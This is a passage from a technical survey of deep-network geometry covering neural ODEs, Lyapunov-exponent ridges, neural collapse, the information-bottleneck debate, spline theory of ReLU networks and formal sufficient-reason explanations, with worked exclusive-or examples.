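x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + (1/L) f(x_ℓ, θ_ℓ).

Let layer ℓ correspond to the time t = ℓ/L, so that each layer takes a time of 1/L. Dividing the change in x by that time gives f. As L grows, the ratio becomes a derivative:

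dx/dt = f(x, θ(t)), for t from 0 to 1.

The network is thus Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation. If f(x) = x, for example, each layer multiplies its input by 1 + 1/L. Ten layers turn 1 into 2.59, a hundred turn it into 2.70, and the exact solution is e, about 2.72. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/L if f is smooth and the weights change smoothly from layer to layer. A model that uses the equation itself instead of separate layers is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE.

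### Training as a control problem

Control theory studies how to steer a system over time, as when an engineer chooses a rocket's thrust at each moment so that it reaches its target. Here the weights θ(t) correspond to the thrust. Training adjusts θ(t) so that the training inputs reach final states x(1) with low loss, usually with a penalty (λ/2)∫‖θ(t)‖² dt on large weights.

A change to θ at time t affects everything that happens afterwards. To keep track of this, define the adjoint p(t) as the gradient of the final loss with respect to the state at time t. At the end p(1) is just the gradient of the loss, and earlier values follow by solving backwards:

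−dp/dt = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ p.

Now change the weights by a small amount u(t). The state changes by some ξ(t), which starts at zero and obeys dξ/dt = (∂f/∂x)ξ + (∂f/∂θ)u. When we differentiate the product p·ξ, the two terms in ∂f/∂x cancel and leave p·(∂f/∂θ)u. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives p(1)·ξ(1), the change in the final loss. The gradient at time t is therefore

G(t) = average over examples of (∂f/∂θ)ᵀ p(t), plus λθ(t).

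For a network with separate layers, the backward equation becomes p_ℓ = (I + (1/L) ∂f/∂x)ᵀ p_{ℓ+1}, which is ordinary backpropagation. If f = θx, with a single weight per layer, x grows at the rate θ going forwards and p grows at the same rate going backwards. Their product is the same at every depth, so without the penalty all layers get the same gradient.

Peyré also proves that depth alone does not make these signals explode or vanish. If the slope of f never exceeds K, a network of any depth stretches a small change in its input by at most a factor of e^K, and for large L it shrinks the change by at most a factor of about e^K. Training can still be hard, though. In an exactly solvable example that Peyré credits to Raphaël Barboni, every local minimum is a global one, but the saddle points between them get extremely flat as the depth grows.

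### What a flow cannot do

A continuous flow on a line cannot swap the points −1 and 1, because the solutions starting there would have to meet. If f has a bounded slope, only one solution passes through each point at each time, so solutions that start apart never meet.

But a network with a single large step can make the swap. With f(x) = −2x and L = 1, the layer computes x − 2x = −x. The table shows what happens to the same f when more layers take smaller steps.

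| Layers | Where 1 ends up | Where −1 ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Continuous flow | 0.14 | −0.14 |

Two layers merge the points, which no flow can do either. From three layers on, the points keep their order.

Adding a dimension also removes the obstacle. In a plane, a half turn about the origin swaps 1 and −1 without a collision.

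A flow on a line keeps points in order, which can prevent a classifier from separating the classes. If we place the four exclusive-or inputs on a line by their sum s = x1 + x2, they lie at 0, 1 and 2, with classes 0, 1 and 0. A flow along that line leaves class 1 in the middle, where no single threshold can separate it from class 0. If we add a second coordinate y that starts at 0 and obeys dy/dt = 1 − (s − 1)², the middle point rises to y = 1 by t = 1 while the others stay at 0, and a threshold at y = 0.5 separates the classes. Similarly, no flow in the plane can move a disc out of a ring around it, but a flow in three dimensions can lift it out.

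These theorems do not automatically apply to a trained network. Peyré stresses that the factor 1/L is a deliberate choice and that many practical residual networks don't include it. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) describes the usual residual network as Euler's method with step size 1, so adding layers increases the total integration time without making the steps smaller. Weights can also differ sharply between neighbouring layers, and many networks change the number of dimensions between layers.

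Before treating a finite network as a flow, one should therefore check the slope of each layer's correction. If the slope stays below 1 in magnitude, the layer cannot merge two inputs, and on a line it cannot reorder them. The correction in the single-step swap has a slope of magnitude 2. A network with corrections that steep may work in ways that no flow can reproduce, and describing it as a flow would then be inaccurate.

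### Ridges of high sensitivity

Physicists who study fluids often ask how fast two nearby particles drift apart. The same question makes sense for two nearby inputs to a network. Let J(x) be the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and let Λ₁(x) be its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the network stretches any tiny change to x. Over L layers, the maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

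λ₁(x) = (1/L) log Λ₁(x).

A ten-layer network that stretches some small change by a factor of 1,024 has an exponent of 0.69, which means that the change doubles at each layer on average. A negative exponent means that all small changes shrink. One can compute the exponent up to any layer.

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped this exponent over the input space. In their first experiment, they used 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating two classes. They trained fully connected networks with the smooth tanh activation function to at least 98% accuracy and measured the exponent at the last hidden layer. High values formed a ridge along the circle, and in deep networks the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the circle.

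The ridges were clearest in deep, narrow networks. Adding layers eventually stopped raising the total stretch on the ridge, because the network only has to turn the gap between neighbouring training points of opposite classes into an output difference of about 1. The ridges faded as the layers got wider, so a map of the exponent shows little in very wide networks. In this lazy regime, random hidden weights already spread the data over so many dimensions that training the output layer alone separates the classes, though fully trained networks still made fewer errors.

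Storm and colleagues then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units on MNIST, to an accuracy of 98.88%. To draw a map, they passed the data through an extra layer of two units, where the digits formed ten clusters. Exponents were low or negative inside the clusters and higher around them. Test images with high exponents were more often misclassified, and the predictions of ten networks trained from different starting weights were less certain for these images. When the team gradually altered a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and fell again beyond it. These results are good evidence that the ridges follow class boundaries in this network. However, they come from a narrow, fully connected network trained on an easy dataset, not from the convolutional networks that classify photographs.

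Kuehn and Wöhrer found the same kind of ridge in neural ODEs that separate two interlocking crescents in the plane. They also penalised large exponents during training, which lowered the ridge and made the model harder to fool with small changes to the input.

Whether a ridge must mark a boundary depends on which output is measured and which loss the network was trained with. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, showed this for idealised classifiers that have learned the optimal output. Consider two classes that form round Gaussian clouds of unit spread with centres 2 apart, and let r be the distance from the boundary halfway between them. With cross-entropy, the logit difference is 2r, which has the same slope everywhere. Softmax turns it into a probability that is steepest at the boundary. With squared error on targets of −1 and 1, the score itself is an S-shaped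 curve, also steepest there. The table gives the stretching factor Λ₁ in each case.

| Quantity measured | Training loss | At the boundary | At distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Logit difference | Cross-entropy | 2 | 2 |
| Score | Squared error | 1 | 0.071 |

All three have the same boundary, but the logits trained with cross-entropy have no ridge there. With three symmetrically placed classes, the boundary can even be a valley, where the probabilities are less sensitive than just beside it. This happens near the point where all three classes meet, as long as the two tied classes each have a probability below about 0.379. Panahi and colleagues believe they are the first to report this, and the effect also appeared in a small trained network.

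Storm and colleagues measured sensitivity in the hidden layers, where high sensitivity does not always mark a decision boundary, because a hidden unit can be very sensitive at a point where it does not affect the output. On the crescents, Panahi and colleagues found that 924 of 4,813 test points had a higher hidden sensitivity than the nearest point on the boundary. After fine-tuning designed to remove this effect, only 6 did, and accuracy hardly changed. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same decisions with quite different sensitivity maps. A ridge of high sensitivity can suggest where a boundary lies, but confirming it requires checking the network's predictions.

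### Neural collapse

Where the layers finally take the data is better documented than the route. In the last hidden layer, let μ_c be the average feature vector of the training examples in class c, and let μ_G be the average over all C classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported four tendencies in networks that train on after reaching zero training error:

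- The features of each class shrink to a single point, so the within-class covariance goes to zero.
- The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The last layer's weights for class c become proportional to μ_c − μ_G.
- The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

The value of the cosine follows from symmetry. When the classes are equally large, the C centred means, scaled to length 1, add up to zero. The squared length of their sum, C + C(C − 1) cos, is therefore also zero, so the cosine is −1/(C − 1). No arrangement with equal angles can spread the means further apart than this one, which is called a regular simplex. The means of two classes point in opposite directions, those of three classes are 120° apart, and those of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are about 96° apart.

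Papyan and colleagues tested three convolutional architectures on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and saw the same four tendencies throughout. They also proved that if the features have collapsed and their means form a simplex, then the best linear classifier on those features has weights that match those means and picks the class with the nearest mean.

Theorists usually explain the collapse with the unconstrained features model, which treats the outputs of the last hidden layer as variables that can be optimised freely, regardless of the input images. The optimisation problem is then the same for every example of a class, so they all end up with the same features, and the classes spread out as far as the penalty on large values allows. For several loss functions, researchers have proved that the global optimum of this model is exactly the collapsed arrangement.

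This leaves out the rest of the network. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) included it in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They proved that the global optima of deep residual networks and transformers, with a penalty on the weights and a standard normalisation step, are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves as depth grows. But the theorem describes the best possible weights, which training is not guaranteed to reach.

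Collapse also builds up through the layers. In deep linear networks, according to *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), the spread within classes divided by the spread between them falls by at least a constant factor per layer. If each layer halved it, ten layers would reduce it about a thousandfold. The paper also found a similar decline in experiments with ReLU networks. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) examined the order in which layers collapsed in a network with three hidden layers, using 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the one before it followed, and the first collapsed least. They call this result preliminary, though *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) also cites later work that found weaker collapse in intermediate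 layers.

A flow can only approximate this end state, whereas a ReLU layer can merge a whole class into a single point. If the flow's slope is at most K, it cannot bring two points closer by more than a factor of e^K, so shrinking the distance between them a thousandfold requires a K of at least 6.9.

### Does collapse explain test accuracy?

Papyan and colleagues thought that collapse improves generalisation. Their main evidence was that test accuracy kept rising after training error reached zero. It rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The three exceptions were among the harder tasks, and the largest drop was for a DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.04% to 62.38%. For each combination, they also chose the learning rate that gave the best test error at the end of training, which favours runs that improved late. The networks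 also became more resistant to small malicious changes in the images, mostly after training error reached zero. Both trends show that collapse and better performance happened together, but not that one caused the other.

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that collapse also occurs when networks are trained on random labels. Collapse on the training set therefore does not show whether a network generalises or has only memorised. The unconstrained-features model predicts collapse with random labels because it does not take the images into account.

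Hui and colleagues therefore asked whether test images collapse as well, and in their experiments the images did not. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gathered its training images tightly around the class means, but the test images were much more spread out. When training stopped at the same loss, more training data made the test features tighter and the training features looser, so the better network had less collapse on its training set. Full collapse of new images onto the correct means could not be a general law, because it would have to hold even for a network trained on ten examples, which would then classify every new image as well as possible.

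Collapse can also throw away useful distinctions. Hui and colleagues trained networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into just animals and objects, then trained them further to recognise the individual classes. The more collapsed a network was at the end of the first task, the worse it did on the second.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that prevent neural collapse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded loose clusters and nearby class means. The clusters loosened and the angles between the means moved away from those of a simplex, but validation accuracy stayed the same. In their grokking experiments, the clusters began to tighten while the network was still only memorising. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) also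 suppresses collapse, using the same architecture and dataset, and finds that a different geometric measure, computed on the logits, still tracks generalisation.

This seems to conflict with Göring and colleagues' finding that destroying the grouping of classes in the last hidden layer stopped their networks from generalising. But they broke the groups up, which is a stronger intervention than that of Han and colleagues, who loosened the groups but left them separable. The most likely explanation is that new images must land among others of their class, and that it matters little whether the training images of each class have shrunk to a point.

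Han and colleagues argue that relative flatness, a measure of flatness in a single layer that avoids the rescaling objection, is more basic than collapse. When they penalised flat solutions throughout training, a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, compared with a best of about 78%. But they acknowledge that this penalty works against the ordinary loss, which makes the test less clean than the one on collapse. They also prove that collapse leads to relative flatness as the last layer's weights grow. The proof doesn't depend on the labels being correct, so it also covers a collapsed network trained on random labels. Relative flatness therefore cannot be sufficient for generalisation either, and Han and colleagues add the requirement that the training features represent those of new data.

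Collapse therefore mainly describes how fitting ends. It explains much about the decision rule on the training set, where the network picks the nearest of C evenly spaced points, but very little about why the network maps a new photograph near the right point.

### Minimisers built by hand

One can also design the movement of the data directly, without training. *Explicit construction of global minimizers and the interpretability problem in Deep Learning* (Chen, 2025) presents constructions that Chen developed with Patricia Muñoz Ewald. Each hidden layer shrinks one class to a point and leaves the other classes intact. The output layer then maps these points to the correct labels, so the training loss is exactly zero.

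The idea works even in one dimension. Suppose class A lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and class B between 2.5 and 3.5. The layer h = ReLU(x − 1) sends all of A to 0 and shifts B to between 1.5 and 2.5. A second layer, ReLU(1 − h), then sends A to 1 and B to 0. The resulting classifier outputs 1 below x = 1 and 0 above x = 2, and decreases linearly in between.

In more dimensions, the designer chooses weights and biases that make every coordinate negative for the chosen class and positive for the others. ReLU then sets the chosen class's coordinates to zero and leaves the others unchanged. For Q classes of inputs with M numbers each, this takes at least Q hidden layers, none wider than the one before, and Q(M + 2) parameters. For ten classes of inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, that is 30,740 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as in the small Inception network. This number does not grow with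 the number of training examples.

The saving requires the classes to form well-separated clusters or, in the more general theorem, to be separable one after another with flat boundaries. Exclusive-or fails this condition because no straight line can separate its classes. Photographs described by raw pixels are unlikely to meet it either. The theorem, like the random-label construction of Zhang and colleagues, concerns only the training loss.

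Chen partly answers whether gradient descent finds such solutions, for a simplified problem with the output weights fixed. If each layer already acts only on its own class, and most of that class is already in the region that ReLU erases, then training moves the rest there in finite time and the class shrinks to a point. But a layer that leaves its whole class untouched is also a stationary state, so training that starts there stays there. The result shows that the constructed solution attracts nearby starting points, but not that ordinary training from random weights gets close to one.

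Chen gives a different guarantee for networks with more parameters than outputs to fit. He rescales the gradient so that the outputs on the training examples move in a straight line toward their targets. The loss then falls exponentially as long as the outputs can still move in every direction. This method has the same stationary points as ordinary gradient descent, but engineers don't use it. Chen also proves that ordinary gradient descent can remain for a very long time in regions where changing the weights barely changes the loss.

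### The dispute over the information bottleneck

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby conjectured that training has two phases, in which hidden layers first gain information about the labels and then compress the input, discarding whatever does not help to predict the labels. They measured the mutual information I(X; T), which is the number of bits that a hidden layer's output T carries about the input X, and the information that T carries about the label.

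Andrew Saxe and others replied in 2018 that the compression phase depends on the nonlinear function and does not occur with ReLU. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered that their critics had estimated the information poorly.

The central issue is how information is estimated, as a single unit shows. The unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and we measure information by sorting its outputs into bins of width 0.1.

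| Unit | Outputs | Bins occupied | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(0.1x) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.29, 0.38 | 4 | 2 bits |
| tanh(3x) | all above 0.99 | 1 | 0 bits |
| ReLU(3x) | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 4 | 2 bits |

As the weight grows from 0.1 to 3, the tanh unit's four outputs crowd together near 1 and fall into the same bin, so the unit appears to lose all information about the input. The outputs are still different numbers, and in exact arithmetic they identify the input as well as before. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs stay spread out.

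Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the compression in such experiments is geometric. The features of a class cluster together, much as in neural collapse, and coarse measurements register the clustering as lost information. If they are right, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed a real effect but mistook clustering for a loss of information. A weaker form of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's idea still holds, since Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues proved in 2023 that a bound on the generalisation gap can depend on how much information a hidden layer keeps. But classification does not require compression. Running a neural ODE backwards recovers the input exactly from any later state, so its hidden states lose no information, and the hidden states in Kuehn and Wöhrer's example still separate the crescents.

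## Exact descriptions of a single decision

Neural collapse and the flow picture describe whole classes of inputs, but two other programmes make exact statements about a single output. The spline view, developed by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, gives the formula that a network applies to a particular input. Formal explanation, developed by João Marques-Silva, Guy Katz, Shahaf Bassan and others, identifies input features whose values alone guarantee the decision. Both kinds of statement are proven, so they are faithful to the network. It is less clear how broadly they apply and how much they explain.

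### One formula per region

A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For a given input x, let D₁ be a diagonal table with a 1 for every unit in the first hidden layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and define D₂ likewise for the second. A network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

As long as no unit switches on or off, D₁ and D₂ stay the same, and multiplying out gives an affine formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

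f(x) = Ax + c, with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

Each unit in the first layer switches at a flat boundary in the input space. Wherever the first layer's on-off pattern stays the same, the input to each second-layer unit is an affine function of x, so that unit's boundary is flat there too. It bends only where it crosses a first-layer boundary. The inputs that share one on-off pattern therefore form a convex set with flat sides, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Two neighbouring sets occasionally have the same formula and then belong to a single linear region, which need not be convex.

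Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, turned this observation into a general theory. ReLU(z) is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a small patch, so it is the maximum of several affine functions. They proved that any network built from such operations is affine on each region, and wrote out A and c for convolutional and residual networks.

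For the exclusive-or network f, let s = x1 + x2. The first hidden unit is on when s is above 0, and the second when s is above 1. With both off, the score is −0.5. With only the first on, it is s − 0.5. With both on, it is s − 2(s − 1) − 0.5 = 1.5 − s.

| Region | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Formula for f | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s below 0 | off | off | −0.5 | 0 |
| s from 0 to 1 | on | off | s − 0.5 | 1 if s is above 0.5 |
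| s above 1 | on | on | 1.5 − s | 1 if s is below 1.5 |

There are three regions instead of four because the second unit is never on while the first is off. The decision changes at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, where a formula crosses zero. These points lie inside the regions, whose edges are at s = 0 and s = 1.

The score bends upwards at s = 0 and downwards at s = 1. Balestriero and Baraniuk attribute downward bends to negative weights after the first layer, which here is the −2. Without that negative weight, f could bend only upwards, so it could not be positive at s = 1 and negative at both s = 0 and s = 2.

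### What the local formula tells us

At (1, 1) the formula for the score is 1.5 − s, where s is the sum of the inputs. The score is therefore −0.5, raising either input lowers it, and s would have to fall by more than 0.5 for the network to choose class 1. The formula is exact near (1, 1) but fails outside its region. At (0, 0) it gives 1.5, while the real score is −0.5.

The other three binary inputs lie on the edge of a region. At (1, 0), for example, s is 1, and the formulas s − 0.5 and 1.5 − s both give the correct score of 0.5. But the score falls whether x2 goes up or down, and each formula gives a fall in only one of those directions.

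In an image classifier, each row of A has one number for every input value, so it can be displayed as an image. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this row a template. To compute the logit for "ship", the network's formula multiplies each value in the photograph by the corresponding value in the ship template, adds the products, and then adds a constant. The network produces a different set of templates in every region, so classification is not a comparison with a fixed set of stored pictures. All of the network's nonlinearity is in how the input determines the templates, and the formula does not explain why a photograph of a ship leads to one template rather than another.

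The formula is much smaller than the network, but still large. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment takes 2,352 input values and has more than 1.6 million weights, while the formula for one of its decisions has 23,530 numbers.

### How far the formula reaches

To find how far an input x is from the edge of its region, take each hidden unit's value z before the ReLU, divide its size by the length of its gradient with respect to the input, and find the smallest result:

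distance = min over units of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

For f at (1, 1), the first unit gives 2/√2 = 1.41 and the second 1/√2 = 0.71. The formula 1.5 − s therefore holds for any change to the input shorter than 0.71.

In larger networks, inputs lie much closer to the edge of the region where their exact formula holds. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST to between 95% and 98% test accuracy. Throughout training, the average distance to the nearest edge stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. For 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level out of 255 moves the image by 0.004, so the exact formula for a digit may apply to almost no other image.

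Crossing a region's edge may change the formula only slightly, however. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many neighbouring regions had similar formulas. A local formula can therefore remain a good approximation well beyond the region where it is exact, but the spline theory does not guarantee this, so one has to check it for each network.

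### Counting regions

Each hidden unit is either on or off, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns. Some networks come close to exponential growth. A known construction produces a zigzag with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units, so 34 units give 1,024 teeth. But when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

Ordinary networks have far fewer regions along any line or plane than the theoretical limit. In the MNIST experiments, a straight line through the input space crossed about as many regions as the network had hidden units. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves a matching result for very wide random networks with a single input: the expected number of regions is the number of hidden units plus one, up to a smaller correction. In a plane, the count starts at about N²/2, where N is the number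 of hidden units. For a network with three layers of 20 units, that is 1,800, compared with a theoretical limit of 2^60, or about 10^18.

Hanin and Rolnick explain why depth does not multiply the regions in a typical network. To add many regions, a unit must switch on and off repeatedly as the network's input moves along a line. The signal reaching the unit must therefore cross the same threshold many times, which requires very large or carefully coordinated weights. Random initialisation rarely produces such weights, and gradient descent seems to have trouble finding them.

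Their theorem is weaker for the full space of images than for a plane. It bounds the average number of regions per unit of volume by (TN)^d/d!, where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant, but only when N is at least d. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so for a network of N = 60 units the theorem again gives only 2^60. The number of regions has therefore been shown to be small only on lines and planes, which does not imply that a complete list of a classifier's formulas would be manageable.

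The count also does little to explain generalisation. Even when Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorise random data, the number of regions stayed close to its initial value. Other researchers also measure the shapes of regions. For example, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) records each region's volume, elongation and number of sides.

### How regions move during training

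Over 20 passes through the MNIST training set, Hanin and Rolnick saw the number of regions fall slightly and then recover. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained for much longer and found a larger change. They trained a ReLU network 200 units wide on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps, or 20,000 passes through the data. They estimated the density of regions near an image by counting the hidden units that switched on or off within a small neighbourhood of it.

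The density near the data fell, rose and then fell again. The last fall began at about 10,000 steps, long after the network had fitted its training images. At about the same time, the network began to correctly classify many test images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. The researchers used *SplineCam* (2023), a tool that computes the regions in a plane exactly, to plot a plane through three training images. The plots showed region edges gathering around the decision boundary.

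Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) describe a similar run in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*. When training continued for about 37 times as long as it took to fit the data, the number of regions in the plane halved, and nearly all the remaining regions were at the decision boundary. The slopes of the formulas near the training images also shrank. In such a network, the local formula for a training image holds over a wider area.

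This may not happen in most standard image classifiers. Many of them use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input by its mean and spread over the current batch. Balestriero and colleagues show that batch normalisation draws region edges towards the training data, the opposite of the late movement. Humayun and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, and report that the delayed improvement does not occur when it is used.

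In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) reproduced the late fall and began a theory of it. They define local complexity as the density of region edges near the data, averaged over small random shifts in the biases. They prove that local complexity limits, up to a constant, how much the network's output can vary over the data, which links sparse regions to robustness. They also connect the movement of regions to the difference between lazy training, where the regions hardly change, and rich training, where they move substantially. Predicting that movement remains an open problem even for shallow networks.

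### The objection from smooth units

Yamaç, Duman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces*, object that spline theory applies only to ReLU, with limited extensions to smooth units. The first claim is slightly too strong, since the theory covers every piecewise-linear unit, including absolute values and max-pooling. But many recent networks, including most large language models, use smooth units such as SiLU, which computes z/(1 + exp(−z)). A network of such units is not exactly affine on any region.

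Balestriero and Baraniuk prove in *Mad Max* that a piecewise-affine network can approximate a smooth one as closely as desired. The resulting formula is exact only for the approximation, so using it to explain a decision by the smooth network also requires showing that the error is too small to affect that decision.

*From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) describes a unit's output as a choice between two affine functions, 0 and z. ReLU outputs the larger one. If the unit instead weights the two by the softmax formula, z gets the weight exp(z)/(1 + exp(z)), which is sigmoid(z). The output is then z·sigmoid(z), which is SiLU, so SiLU is a soft version of ReLU. An adjustable parameter β changes the weight to sigmoid(βz/(1 − β)), which gives SiLU at β = 0.5 and approaches ReLU as β approaches 1.

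The exclusive-or network shows what this version loses. If we replace both ReLUs in f with SiLUs, the score at (1, 1) becomes a weighted average of four formulas:

| Units on | Formula | Value at (1, 1) | Weight at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| First only | s − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Both | 1.5 − s | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| Second only | 1.5 − 2s | −2.5 | 0.09 |

The average, −0.20, includes a formula for the second unit being on alone, which never happens in the ReLU network. The weights also change with every change to the input, so no single affine formula holds over any area. Decisions can change too, as at (0, 0), where the new score of 0.04 puts the input in the wrong class.

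*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats SiLU as its input multiplied by a gate, sigmoid(z), and holds the gate fixed when passing signals backwards. This yields an affine formula with the right value at x but the wrong slope. At z = 2, for example, the gate is 0.88, while the slope of SiLU is 1.09.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also concludes that smooth units need probabilities in place of an on-off code. For networks with such units, spline theory no longer gives an exact affine description of a decision, and Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully cover transformers. The theory remains useful for analysing networks, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) builds on it.

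### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Formal explanation does not depend on a network having an affine formula. It starts from a set of inputs that count as possible alternatives to x. A set S of features is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the decision:

for every allowed x′, if x′_i = x_i for all i in S, then class(x′) = class(x).

The values of all the features together always determine the classifier's decision, so researchers look for a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values determine the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set.

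A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question, namely which features could change the decision. A set T can do so if

some allowed x′ has x′_i = x_i for all i outside T, and class(x′) ≠ class(x).

A contrastive explanation should also contain no unnecessary features. Changing a set of features can change the decision exactly when the features outside the set are not sufficient for it. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, one could change the decision while keeping the whole sufficient reason fixed.

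The exclusive-or network, restricted to binary inputs, assigns (1, 1) to class 0. Fixing only x1 at 1 does not guarantee class 0, because (1, 0) is in class 1. Fixing only x2 at 1 does not guarantee it either, because (0, 1) is also in class 1. The only sufficient reason is therefore both inputs together. There are two contrastive explanations, x1 alone and x2 alone, because changing either one changes the class.

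Forcing the second hidden unit to zero makes the network compute "or", which chooses class 1 at (1, 1). Now x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are each sufficient alone, so a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. The only contrastive explanation is both inputs together, because the class changes only if both change to 0.

### The deletion algorithm

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, set out the standard way to find a sufficient reason:

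1. Start with all the features in S.
2. Pick a feature and ask a verifier whether S would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, remove it. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

A verifier is a program that either proves that every input in a specified set gets the same class or finds a counterexample. For a ReLU network it can do this exactly, because within each region the question involves only affine formulas and linear inequalities. In the worst case there are exponentially many regions to check, so each query can take a lot of computation.

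The algorithm needs to test each feature only once. If S is not sufficient without a feature, no subset of S without that feature is sufficient either, so a feature the algorithm keeps will still be needed after it removes others. A photograph with 1,024 pixels therefore needs 1,024 queries.

Originally, researchers allowed the other features to take any values at all. Most recent tools restrict each to a small interval around its actual value, which makes verification more practical. It also avoids having to guarantee the decision for images in which most pixels are arbitrary noise. But the sufficient reason then depends on the size of the interval. At (1, 1), if each input may change by at most ε, the exclusive-or network has these sufficient reasons:

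| Allowed change ε | Sufficient reasons at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | The empty set |
| Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | x1 alone, or x2 alone |
| Above 0.5 | x1 and x2 together |

Suppose ε = 0.4 and the algorithm tries to remove x1 first. With x2 fixed at 1, the sum s stays between 1.6 and 2.4, so the network still predicts class 0 and the algorithm removes x1. It then tries to remove x2. With both inputs free, s can fall to 1.2, where the score is 0.3 and the predicted class is 1, so the algorithm keeps x2. If it had started with x2, it would have kept x1 instead.

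The second network for exclusive-or, g, has the same sufficient reasons as f at all four binary inputs for every value of ε, even though f depends on the sum of the inputs and g on their difference. A sufficient reason identifies the features that determine a decision, but not the rule that connects them to it. The affine formulas distinguish f from g, so the two kinds of exact description complement each other.

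### Removing many pixels at once

Testing one pixel at a time is slow, but pixels that can each be removed safely on their own may not be safe to remove together. For example, at ε = 0.4, either input of the exclusive-or network can vary safely, but not both at once. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating the combined effect of the pixels in advance.

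Their tool, FAME, computes an affine upper bound on each rival class's logit minus the chosen class's logit, valid for every allowed input. Let b be the value of this bound at the actual input, and let c_j be the most that pixel j can add to it. The tool may free a set of pixels, meaning that it lets them vary, if for every rival class

b + Σ c_j ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the freed pixels. For f at (1, 1) with ε = 0.4, the formula 1.5 − s holds for all the allowed inputs and can serve as the bound. Here b is −0.5 and each input can add at most 0.4. Freeing one gives −0.1, which is safe, and freeing both gives 0.3, which is not.

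In a larger network, the allowed inputs usually spread over many regions, and the bound must lie above the score in all of them, so it may be too loose to free many pixels. FAME therefore begins by limiting how many pixels may vary at once, frees as many as it can, recalculates tighter bounds and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually. The result is always sufficient, but it may contain pixels that a more precise verifier could remove.

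### The scale of current tools

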